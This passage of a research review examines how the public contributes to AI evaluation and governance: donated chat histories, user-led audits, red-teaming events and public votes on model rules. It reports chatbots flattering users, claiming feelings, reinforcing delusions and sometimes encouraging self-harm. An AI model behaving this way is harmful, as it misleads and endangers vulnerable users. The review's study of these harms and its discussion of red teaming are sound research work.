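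The first row probably exaggerates the change, because people who write more have more chances to do anything at least once. Suppose that the share of a woman's turns that treat ChatGPT as a companion stays at 5%. Her chance of having at least one such turn in a month is 40% if she has 10 turns and 69% if she has 23. The figures for personal data have the same weakness. The second row is a fairer measure, and it still shows an increase of more than half. Conversations with ChatGPT as a companion also grew longer, and by mid-2025 they were about as long as the others.

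The increase in human-like language came from ChatGPT rather than its users. The share of users' messages with such language stayed between 20% and 30%. In ChatGPT's replies, the measure counts phrases such as "I am glad". It is rather crude, since it counts users as treating the system like a person if they write "you" or "please", as most people would to anything that answers in sentences.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to alignment because it concerns who directs the conversation. GPT-4o counted a suggestion as followed if ChatGPT ended its reply with a question or an offer and the user took it up. Over the whole period, users followed about 43% of such suggestions. Followed suggestions were most common in companion conversations, 42% of which contained at least one, compared with 25% of conversations in which ChatGPT acted as an adviser.

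ChatGPT also made suggestions more often after the release of GPT-4o, so the increase does not show that users became four times as compliant. Many suggestions are harmless, such as an offer to put the answer in a table. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because Karnam and colleagues describe 11% and almost 50% as shares of conversations, but the graph they cite plots shares of turns.

Two features of the study limit all these results. In a sample of 50 conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' in only 75% of cases for suggestions and 72% for ChatGPT's role. GPT-4o may have made different mistakes as the style of the conversations changed, which could have created a false trend, although a constant error rate could not. The recruitment rule also excluded everyone who tried ChatGPT for a month and gave up. People who stay with a product for years have probably found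 more uses for it, so some growth in reliance is to be expected in a group chosen this way.

### Conversations from people who say they were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, used donated chat histories. Several donors were members of the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The organisation obtained their consent and removed identifying details before the researchers read the chats. Other people uploaded their histories through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and journalists referred some participants.

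The final sample consisted of 19 people and 391,562 messages. Moore and colleagues left out eight histories that were not in English, some that they could not process, and those without signs of delusion, so all 19 contain delusions by selection. About half of the histories involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that an AI was conscious.

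These donors were contributors in a fuller sense than the people who sold their histories for $5. Many came forward because they thought something had gone wrong, some through a community of people with similar experiences. But the researchers, who included a psychiatrist, decided what to look for, drawing up 28 categories of message by reading the histories and discussing them among themselves. People who had lived through such an episode might have suggested other categories, such as messages that first made them doubt the chatbot. Relatives supplied some of the histories. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have donated that history.

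A Gemini model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' in 78% of a sample of 560. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. In 21% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot described itself as having feelings or consciousness. In over a third, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, as when one told a user that his idea was the kind that "becomes multi-billion-dollar IP".

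The researchers checked the most serious categories by hand. Gemini had flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The researchers did not read every message that Gemini had not flagged, so they may have missed some expressions of suicidal thoughts.

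Some of the other figures are unreliable. Moore and colleagues put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages, those that flatter or uncritically affirm the user, at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. They also give two counts of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, 19 and 15, and two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, a third of cases and 17%. The 17% may be a slip, because it nearly matches the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence (16.7%). Gemini's agreement with the researchers was barely better than chance for one category, chatbots' false claims about their own abilities.

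Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to express love and to keep writing.

The uncertainty about percentages matters less for the most serious findings, because a few clear cases are enough to show that chatbots have encouraged self-harm. However, most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, so researchers would need new conversations to find out whether current models behave the same way.

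### Does the chatbot influence the user?

People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, so a chatbot might supply the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this possibility from a feedback loop in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false statements.

They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, obtained from the Human Line Project and through media contacts. These are almost certainly the same 19 people that Moore and colleagues studied, since the teams overlap and the message counts are nearly equal. The two papers therefore analyse the same small group, so the second does not replicate the first.

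Their statistical model estimates how likely the next message is to endorse a delusion. Each earlier message that endorsed one raises the odds, and the effect shrinks with every turn. In simplified form:

Log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's usual level + remaining influence of the user's earlier messages + remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier messages

If a message's influence has a half-life of two turns, half of it remains after two turns and a quarter after four. New delusional messages can arrive before the old influence has faded, and the effects then add up. Mehta and colleagues estimated the influence in each direction separately. The last column below shows their averages converted from log-odds to odds.

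| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Half-life in turns | Odds of a delusional message multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| From user to chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| From chatbot to user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| From user's own messages to user | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| From chatbot's own messages to chatbot | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded so fast that its average influence was small. The chatbot's own earlier messages mattered most. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This is plausible because each reply depends on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own messages.

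To test for a feedback loop, the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model. The model then predicted the users' messages much worse, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Economists call this Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict.

Despite the name, it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused anything. Suppose a user brings up time travel and discusses it with the chatbot for 20 messages. The chatbot's statements about time travel will help predict the user's next one, even if he would have carried on without encouragement. The labelling may add to the problem, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so one delusional message may have made the ones after it look delusional too. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an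 experiment could settle the question, and that it would be unethical to provoke delusions for one.

Researchers can still experiment on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations in tests, and they want developers to check whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion. A tester could take a donated conversation up to that point and have several models write the next reply. This would put no one at risk and would show which models correct the mistake, though not how the correction would affect a person.

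### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Both delusion studies lack a comparison group. A larger Stanford study of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, had a wider range of users. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. They paid participants $4 for the survey and offered another $20 for donating conversations. In total, 237 people donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. A browser extension let donors review their conversations and remove sensitive passages before uploading.

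The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. The researchers identified companionship in three ways: people's stated main reason for using chatbots, their descriptions of the relationship, and the share of their donated sessions that a language model classified as companionship. On all three measures, people who used chatbots more for companionship had lower well-being. The donated conversations are useful mainly because they agree with the survey answers, since a link found only in the survey might have reflected how unhappy people describe their habits.

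The conversations did not support some of the survey's other findings. Survey respondents who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but the donated conversations showed no such relationship. The survey also suggested that using chatbots for companionship was associated with especially low well-being among the most intensive users. That result appeared when the team used people's stated main reason for using chatbots, but not with either of the other measures.

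In the study's preprint, people with few close friends and relatives had lower well-being, as did people who used chatbots for companionship. Intensive use was associated with somewhat higher well-being, and more strongly so among people with small social networks. Stanford University (2026) gives a simpler account that instead links intense use by people with small networks to poor well-being.

The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, because the researchers measured well-being only once. They can't tell whether chatbot companionship made people unhappy, unhappy people sought it out, or both.

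### Selection bias

Differences between donors and other users can badly distort the results when the harm under study is a reason to donate. Suppose a chatbot has harmed 100 of its 1,000 users. The harmed users are angrier and more motivated, so 6% of them donate, compared with 2% of the rest.

| | Users | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Not harmed | 900 | 2% | 18 |
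| Total | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |

Harmed users make up 10% of all users but 25% of donors (6 of 24). A larger study wouldn't correct this overrepresentation. With a million users and the same donation rates, there would be 24,000 donors, and a quarter of them would still be harmed users. Adjusting for age and sex wouldn't correct it either if harmed and unharmed users are alike in those respects.

A researcher who knew both donation rates could correct the figure by dividing the number of donors in each group by its rate. The 6 harmed donors would stand for 100 users and the 18 others for 900. But to know the donation rate among harmed users, she would need to know how many users had been harmed, which is what she wanted to find out. She can at least calculate how much the answer depends on her assumptions:

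Odds of harm among users = odds of harm among donors ÷ (donation rate of harmed users ÷ donation rate of other users)

Among donors, one person was harmed for every three who weren't, so the odds of harm are 1/3. If harmed users are three times as likely to donate as other users, the odds among all users are 1/9, which gives the correct 10%. If both groups are equally likely to donate, 25% of users were harmed. If harmed users are ten times as likely to donate, about 3% were. Reporting this range would be more honest than reporting 25%.

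The sample can also leave out people who were harmed. Someone who still believes that a chatbot has revealed a new law of physics has no reason to answer an appeal for people harmed by chatbots. Others may be too ashamed or too ill to take part. The 19 histories therefore come mostly from cases in which the user or their family recognised that something had gone wrong, and episodes that the user never recognises as harmful may look different.

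### What a selection model can correct

The Character.AI researchers knew more about their non-donors than most researchers do, because everyone had answered the survey. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the service longer, disclosed more to chatbots or had lower well-being.

Their preprint is inconsistent about whether heavy users were more likely to donate. In the text, the researchers write that donors used chatbots more intensively than non-donors. But the regression table they cite for this, and its caption, show that more intensive users were clearly less likely to donate. These findings could both be true if the text describes a simple comparison of averages, since the regression also controls for traits such as self-disclosure. But the researchers cite the regression, so an error in the text is more likely.

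To correct for differences between donors and non-donors, the team used a type of selection model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. A classic use is studying women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who have a job. One of the model's two linked equations estimates each person's chance of donating, and the other estimates how well-being depends on companionship and other traits.

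The idea is that donating reveals something about a person. If someone's known traits made her unlikely to donate and she did so anyway, she probably has some unmeasured reason, such as distress that the survey did not capture. If that reason also affects her well-being, an ordinary regression will be biased. Heckman's method adds a correction to the well-being equation:

Correction = strength of the link between the unmeasured influences × λ

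The value of λ (lambda) falls as a person's estimated chance of donating rises, from about 1.4 at 20% to 0.8 at 50% and 0.2 at 90%. If the strength of the link is −0.5 points on the well-being scale, donors with a 20% chance of donating score 0.7 points lower than their known traits would predict, while those with a 90% chance score 0.1 points lower. The model estimates the strength of the link from the data and removes this effect from the comparison.

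This correction works only under strong assumptions. The unmeasured influences on donation and well-being must follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and the equation modeling who donates must be correct. The correction also works best when at least one factor affects whether people donate but does not directly affect their well-being. Without such a factor, it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

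The Character.AI study had no such factor. The researchers estimated the chance of donating from gender, age, relationship status and length of use, all of which also appear in their well-being equation. They left out self-disclosure and intensity of use, although both had predicted donation in their other regression. The correction is therefore weak evidence that selection did not affect the results. It is more reassuring that the survey and the conversations agree about companionship, because the survey also covered non-donors.

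A future study could correct for this problem cheaply by randomly offering users either $10 or $30 for their conversations. The amount offered would affect who donates but could hardly have affected users' earlier well-being. This still wouldn't correct for people who never joined the survey or for conversations that donors withheld.

Chatbot companies are best placed to provide a representative sample for estimating how common a harm is. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. To estimate the true rate, researchers would also need the companies to say how many users they had checked and how they had found the cases. But company records usually end when the user closes the chat. In separate interviews with many of the same 19 donors, researchers could ask what happened afterwards, and donors described damage to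 their relationships and careers.

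## Can the public test AI systems?

In a user-led audit, ordinary users look for faults in an AI system. They choose what to test, run the tests and judge the results. Donated conversations, by contrast, record what happened to people who weren't testing anything.

Members of the public tested AI systems before anyone built tools for doing so. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted tall pictures that contained both Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell. Twitter's software cropped the previews to McConnell's face, even when the user swapped the men's positions. Other users tried other faces, and Twitter largely abandoned automatic cropping the next year. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* uses the case to show that such tests can be powerful without being very technical. Experts who run such tests may lack the cultural knowledge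 to recognise a harm, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022).

### From hypothesis to report

A company can dismiss a few striking examples as accidents. To show a pattern, an auditor would normally have to judge thousands of outputs, which few people will do in their spare time. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, found a way to start from about 20. They tested it on Perspective API, a widely used program that scores online comments for toxicity. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

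1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample includes extra comments near the borderline.
2. A tool called IndieLabel predicts how she would rate a much larger set of comments. This takes about 30 seconds.
3. She picks a topic she suspects the system handles badly, such as a particular slur. The tool shows her where Perspective's scores differ from her predicted ratings.
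4. She reads the comments, selects those that support her suspicion and explains in a report to the developer what is wrong.

The prediction in step 2 relies on ratings from the people who labelled Perspective's training data. If the auditor's 20 ratings resemble those of labellers who tolerate swearing but not insults aimed at a group, the tool predicts that she would rate other comments as they did. The disagreements it shows her are therefore partly guesses, so she needs to read the comments before she reports anything.

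Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate, for example, and it flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. The auditors sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. Lam thinks developers should know about such disagreements and decide deliberately which side to take. The researchers later released IndieLabel to the public with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, as Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*.

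IndieLabel needs a system that scores existing text, so it doesn't suit systems that produce something new each time. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators, in which users investigate a system, discuss what they find and report it. Over three weeks, 45 students used it on Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. Most of these concerned race and gender, perhaps because people look first for the faults they have heard about. The project also had 84 crowdworkers check the reports, which helps filter out careless ones. But if only a few people can recognise a harm, a majority vote may reject their report.

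Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, go further and give auditors four AI assistants. One suggests prompts to try, another points out possible failures, a third drafts the report and a fourth combines the findings of many audits for the developer's staff. This could save a lot of work, but it could also undermine the reason for asking the public, because auditors who all follow the same assistant's suggestions will tend to find failures the assistant could already identify.

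### MonitrLLM

People who deliberately look for faults in AI systems may miss those that appear in ordinary use. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to record these faults. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes what she wanted and how it went, rates her satisfaction from 1 to 5 and shares a link to the full conversation. She can view or delete her reports at any time.

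In a two-week trial, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States submitted 206 reports. Some of the links had stopped working, which left 194 conversations from 25 students. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the conversations failed by the students' own account, a rate the paper gives as 23.1%. These results are compatible because students rated failed conversations 3.02 on average and the others 4.54:

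(45 × 3.02 + 149 × 4.54) ÷ 194 = 4.19

One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up exchanges, but noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. A company that looked only at average ratings would assume the student was satisfied and miss the inaccuracies.

ChatGPT's most common failure, in 15 conversations, was answering a different question from the one the student had in mind. Ten conversations never reached a usable result despite repeated attempts, and seven contained factual errors. The true number of errors is probably higher, because students could only report those they noticed. Conversations with follow-up prompts failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. The length itself may not cause the failures, since hard tasks may both need more prompts and fail more often. Still, a developer who treats long conversations as a sign of success could be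 wrong.

The failure rate applies only to conversations that students chose to report. The researchers had asked them to submit ones worth reflecting on and to leave out anything private. Thirty of 100 academic conversations and 13 of 60 personal ones failed, but in a sample this small the difference could easily be due to chance, especially since many reports came from the same students.

Ojewale and colleagues argue that most of the failures are visible only to a reader who has the student's notes as well as the conversation. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it, because they read the notes first and counted a failure only when the notes or the rating indicated one. To find out what the notes add, they would have needed other readers to judge the conversations without the notes. The researchers also acknowledge that they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves,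 although they want communities to set their own questions.

### DisaBench

Disabled people had more influence over what counted as a failure in DisaBench, a set of tests for harms related to disability. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), all of Microsoft, developed its twelve categories with disabled people and with red teamers, who try to make AI systems fail to expose their weaknesses. Over 100 disabled people each attended one of five hour-long online workshops. Five working sessions then refined the list. A category stayed only if red teamers had observed the harm in a model's output and disabled contributors considered it meaningful, which effectively gave the contributors a veto. The final categories include physical harm, stereotyping, pity and "digital strain", such as very long or inconsistently formatted answers that overload some readers.

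Red teamers and disability experts on the team, not the workshop participants, wrote the 175 test prompts, 26 of which began as drafts by GPT-4o. Of these prompts, 81 were ordinary requests and 94 were meant to provoke a harmful answer. The team gave every prompt to three models, which produced 525 prompt-response pairs. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each pair without knowing which model had answered. They agreed that 67 responses were harmful and disagreed about 143. A fifth person settled the disagreements and judged 57 of the 143 harmful, which brought the total to 124, or 23.6% of all responses.

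Even ordinary requests led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. A model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Someone who felt unsafe leaving the house received a list of everything that could go wrong outdoors. General safety tests often check for slurs, threats and illegal instructions, and neither answer contains any. Two automatic filters, one of them OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that annotators considered harmful.

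The gap is striking, but the comparison favours the annotators because the filters look for overt abuse and were bound to miss bad advice about eggs. A harder test would have compared the annotators with a capable language model that judged the same responses using the twelve categories. Kim and colleagues deliberately provide no automatic judge, because they think this work needs people with relevant experience.

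Such people don't always agree either. The annotators gave the same verdict on 73% of pairs, which sounds high. But each verdict was "harmful" only 26.4% of the time on average, so two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree on most pairs too:

Agreement by chance = 0.264² + 0.736² = 0.61

Cohen's kappa, a common measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

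Kappa = (0.73 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was only 0.09 for pity. Kim and colleagues attribute this to real disagreement among disabled people about what counts as pitying, rather than to vague instructions, because the same instructions led to much more agreement about physical harm. The figure is rough because it is based on only 11 prompts on pity.

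The project has other limits. The three authors were among the annotators, so some people judged answers to prompts that they or their colleagues had written. Microsoft's own model, Phi-4, had the lowest rate of harmful responses (16%, compared with 23% for Grok-3 and 32% for Llama 4 Maverick). Hiding the models' names offers some protection against favouritism in the ratings, but not in the choice of harms to test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that working for a developer may have made them prefer to test for harms the company could fix.

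### A health benchmark for India

Tests of chatbots in Indian languages often use questions translated from English. *Samiksha*, a health benchmark first released in September 2025, starts with what people in India might ask. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In one, a woman who has had a caesarean section asks about the risks of a vaginal birth next time, while everyone around her says it is time for another child. In another, someone asks whether wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile. After that, 23 data workers, including 12 who had written questions, judged three models' answers.

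| | What community members contributed | What the research team decided |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | – | Health in India, the three languages and the models to test |
| Topics | Organisations described what people ask about | Eight themes and a category for everything else |
| Questions | Data workers wrote them and could skip topics | Examples, training and requests for revision |
| Criteria | Organisations described good and bad answers | Four criteria for rating answers |
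| Judgments | Data workers rated and compared answers | The rating scale and the analysis |

Some of the community's advice was lost in this process. The organisations stressed that a good answer should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave out something important. But each model got one question and gave one reply, so the test couldn't measure how well it would have used those details. A model that asked for them might have lost marks for an incomplete answer. The team's example questions also influenced the writers, several of whom wrote about rat bites after an example about snakebite.

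The data workers were not typical of the people the organisations serve, who include poor and rural communities. They were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 question writers had at least an undergraduate education. They found it hard to judge whether medical answers were accurate. The researchers had decided against writing reference answers because many of the questions had no single correct answer. That is reasonable for a question about family conflict, but riskier for one about tuberculosis, where a fluent but wrong answer could score well.

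Hamna and colleagues also had two AI models rate the answers. The models' ratings correlated moderately with each other (0.40) but only weakly with the data workers' ratings (0.13), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The data workers preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o's ratings favored Sarvam-M. The researchers conclude that automated judges can't replace people here, because people were better at noticing missing information and subtle errors. Without ratings from doctors, it is hard to know who was right about the medicine, but native speakers are surely better judges of whether an answer is clear to a Malayalam speaker.

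### The public test at DEF CON 31

The best-known public test of chatbots took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI organised it with support from the White House. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied eight language models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and earned points for completing any of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make a false claim, reveal private information or produce a stereotype. Participants didn't know whose model they were testing. In total, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations.

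The organisers presented the event as a way to open up testing that companies usually do in private, and they recruited students from community colleges as well as hackers. Critics doubted how much such an event can show. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), by researchers from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, argues that red teaming works best for specific, well-defined failures and cannot replace outside audits or assessments of a system's effects on people. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, found little agreement on what red teaming should cover or how to report it, and warned that it could become "security theater".

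The design supports the critics on some points. The 50-minute sessions could not detect harms that build up slowly. Participants chose their challenges and tried to make the models fail, so the share of successful attempts is weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. The organisers also wrote the challenges, so members of the public supplied ingenuity and labour but had little say in what counted as a harm.

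The following year's event was smaller and more open-ended. At DEF CON 32, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They could report any flaw missing from the model's documentation. A panel from the model's safety programme ruled on the reports, paid for those it accepted and decided what to change in the documentation.

### Do lay testers find what experts miss?

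Members of the public sometimes test AI systems. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which researchers designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, reports that users have in many cases found problems that expert auditors missed. But almost any additional group of testers will find something new.

None of these projects ran a controlled comparison of lay testers and experts. Lam and colleagues compared their 17 auditors' findings with those of earlier published audits, which were done without IndieLabel, so experts with the tool might have found the reclaimed slurs too.

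DisaBench offers a more direct comparison, though a weak one. Its fifth judge had experience of red teaming but not of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. But the fifth judge saw only the 143 responses on which the two annotators disagreed. One of the two had called each response harmful, so the annotators' rate was 50%, compared with 40% (57 of 143) for the fifth judge. The gap is modest, and one person's judgments can't show how red teamers in general would differ from disabled people.

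The projects show that lay testers can recognise an unhelpful or insulting answer. They are less reliable on facts outside their experience, as the data workers in India said themselves. A test of medical chatbots should probably have patients judge whether an answer is clear and practical, and doctors judge whether it is true.

### Who has to respond?

Companies don't have to fix the flaws that users find. Lam would like companies to let users audit systems before launch, when developers can still change them easily. Users can also run an audit without a company's cooperation, she told Stanford HAI, but then they have to rely on public pressure. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some user-driven audits have led major technology companies to change or stop using an algorithm, though a student whose homework question ChatGPT misunderstood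 is unlikely to get that much attention.

Testers can also get into trouble, because AI companies' terms often prohibit attempts to produce harmful output, which some tests require. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, lost access to the image generator Midjourney while investigating whether it reproduced scenes from films. Most members of the public don't have lawyers to call, as a university researcher might.

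In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group made three proposals based on practice in software security, where outsiders have reported flaws to companies for decades:

- Testers should follow shared rules of conduct and submit reports in a standard format, so that companies can reproduce and sort them.
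- Companies should accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including harms other than security problems, and give testers legal protection.
- A shared system should pass each report to everyone it concerns, because a flaw in one model often appears in others.

These proposals would make reporting safer and easier, but the company would still decide whether to fix a flaw. A company's promise also covers only its own legal claims against a tester, so it can't protect her from prosecution if the output itself is illegal, or from a lawsuit by another company whose product she tests.

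Testing can also be upsetting. Some of DisaBench's prompts asked for reasons why disabled people should not vote or teach, and the annotators had to read the answers. The project limited sessions to between 60 and 90 minutes and let annotators skip categories that distressed them. These measures are sensible, but the person who finds a category hardest to read may be the one who knows it best. If she skips it, someone with less experience of that harm may have to judge it.

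## Can the public help decide how AI systems should behave?

A tester who reports that a chatbot is too cautious about medicines is relying on her own view of how cautious it should be. Other users may disagree, and the developer has to choose a default for all of them. Researchers and companies have tried several ways to involve the public in that choice. In the largest projects, people mostly rate answers or vote on rules. Methods that let participants decide more have involved far fewer people, and some exist only as proposals.

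### Collecting preferences

Paid raters have influenced chatbots' values for years, although few people would call it participation. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers said they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The raters were making value judgments, but a developer who has only their choices can't tell whose values they reflect or why raters disagreed.

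Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of chatbot answers along with information about the people who gave them. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. Participants first answered questions about their background, described their values and wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave. Each then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, while the others had to be about something important to the participant (two) or controversial in their community or country (two). Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

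Participants had more freedom than most raters because they chose the topics and had no guidelines on what a good answer looks like. They broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it matters that a model reflects particular values. The average rating was 54, and about a third of people scored it below 28 or above 80.

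The qualities people said they wanted in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. A company that asks for general principles may therefore get different guidance from one that asks people to compare answers. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused the mismatch. For example, they told the models to keep answers to 50 words, which gave people who value creativity little chance to reward it.

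The sample is diverse by the standards of AI research, but it skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English and did paid online tasks. The participants also had no say in how their ratings would be used. A developer could use the same ratings to build a different chatbot for each user or a single one that pleases as many people as possible.

### Voting on principles

Ratings show which answer people prefer but not the rule they want the system to follow. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes the rules in a "constitution" and trains the model to follow them, partly by having a model judge answers against them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a document more easily than a mass of choices by crowdworkers. But people can read and debate a constitution without having helped write it.

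Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to let the public write a constitution for an AI system. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They could not balance the sample by race because their survey company did not track it.

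Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give 34 per person, which seems to be the average per statement.)

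The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that training alone could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Excluding those demands was sensible for a training experiment, but it meant the method could not address whether a chatbot should report crimes, which is one of the more important questions the public could be asked.

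### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers could have counted votes, but then a large group could have overruled a small one every time. Polis instead sorts voters into opinion groups. It places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, one almost twice as large as the other. It then scores each statement by how likely a member of each group is to agree with it:

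Estimated agreement in a group = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

Group-aware consensus = the estimates for all groups multiplied together

The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only two people in a group have voted and both agree, the estimate is 75% rather than 100%. If nobody has voted, it is 50%.

Suppose that 98 people in the larger group and 48 in the smaller one vote on two statements:

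| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total agreeing | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 of 98 agree: 81/100 = 0.81 | 20 of 48 agree: 21/50 = 0.42 | 100 of 146 | 0.81 × 0.42 = 0.34 |
| Statement B | 64 of 98 agree: 65/100 = 0.65 | 32 of 48 agree: 33/50 = 0.66 | 96 of 146 | 0.65 × 0.66 = 0.43 |

Statement A has more votes overall, but B scores higher because about two thirds of each group support it. Most of the smaller group did not agree with A, and strong support from the larger group can't fully make up for that.

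In the experiment, neither statement would have entered the constitution. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, which, with two groups of like-minded people, requires about 85% agreement in each group (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72). Americans evidently agreed about a lot, since the median statement scored 0.70 and slightly under half passed.

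*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The formula partly answers the objection, but it protects only the minorities that Polis detects, which are groups of people who vote alike on many statements. Suppose a rule would harm the 3% of users who have a certain disability. These users are spread evenly across the two groups and all vote against the rule, while everyone else votes for it. The rule would still pass easily, with a score of about 0.94 (0.97 × 0.97).

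The score also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found three groups instead of two, 85% agreement in each would have given a score of only 0.61, and the statement would have failed. A high cut-off also favours rules that hardly anyone opposes, such as being honest. Such rules are less helpful when honesty conflicts with kindness, which is where a developer most needs guidance.

### Did the public's constitution change the model?

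Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias in a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories, and did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing.

This shows that a company can train a working model on rules from the public, which was not obvious beforehand. It is weaker evidence that public involvement reduced the bias. The two constitutions also differed in form, because the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public's version, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times. To isolate the effect of participation, they would have needed a third constitution, written by staff in the same style as the public's.

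The researchers also could not directly measure how closely the model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle. Until someone can determine this, participants can't check whether the model follows the rules they agreed on.

### Comparing public opinion with OpenAI's rules

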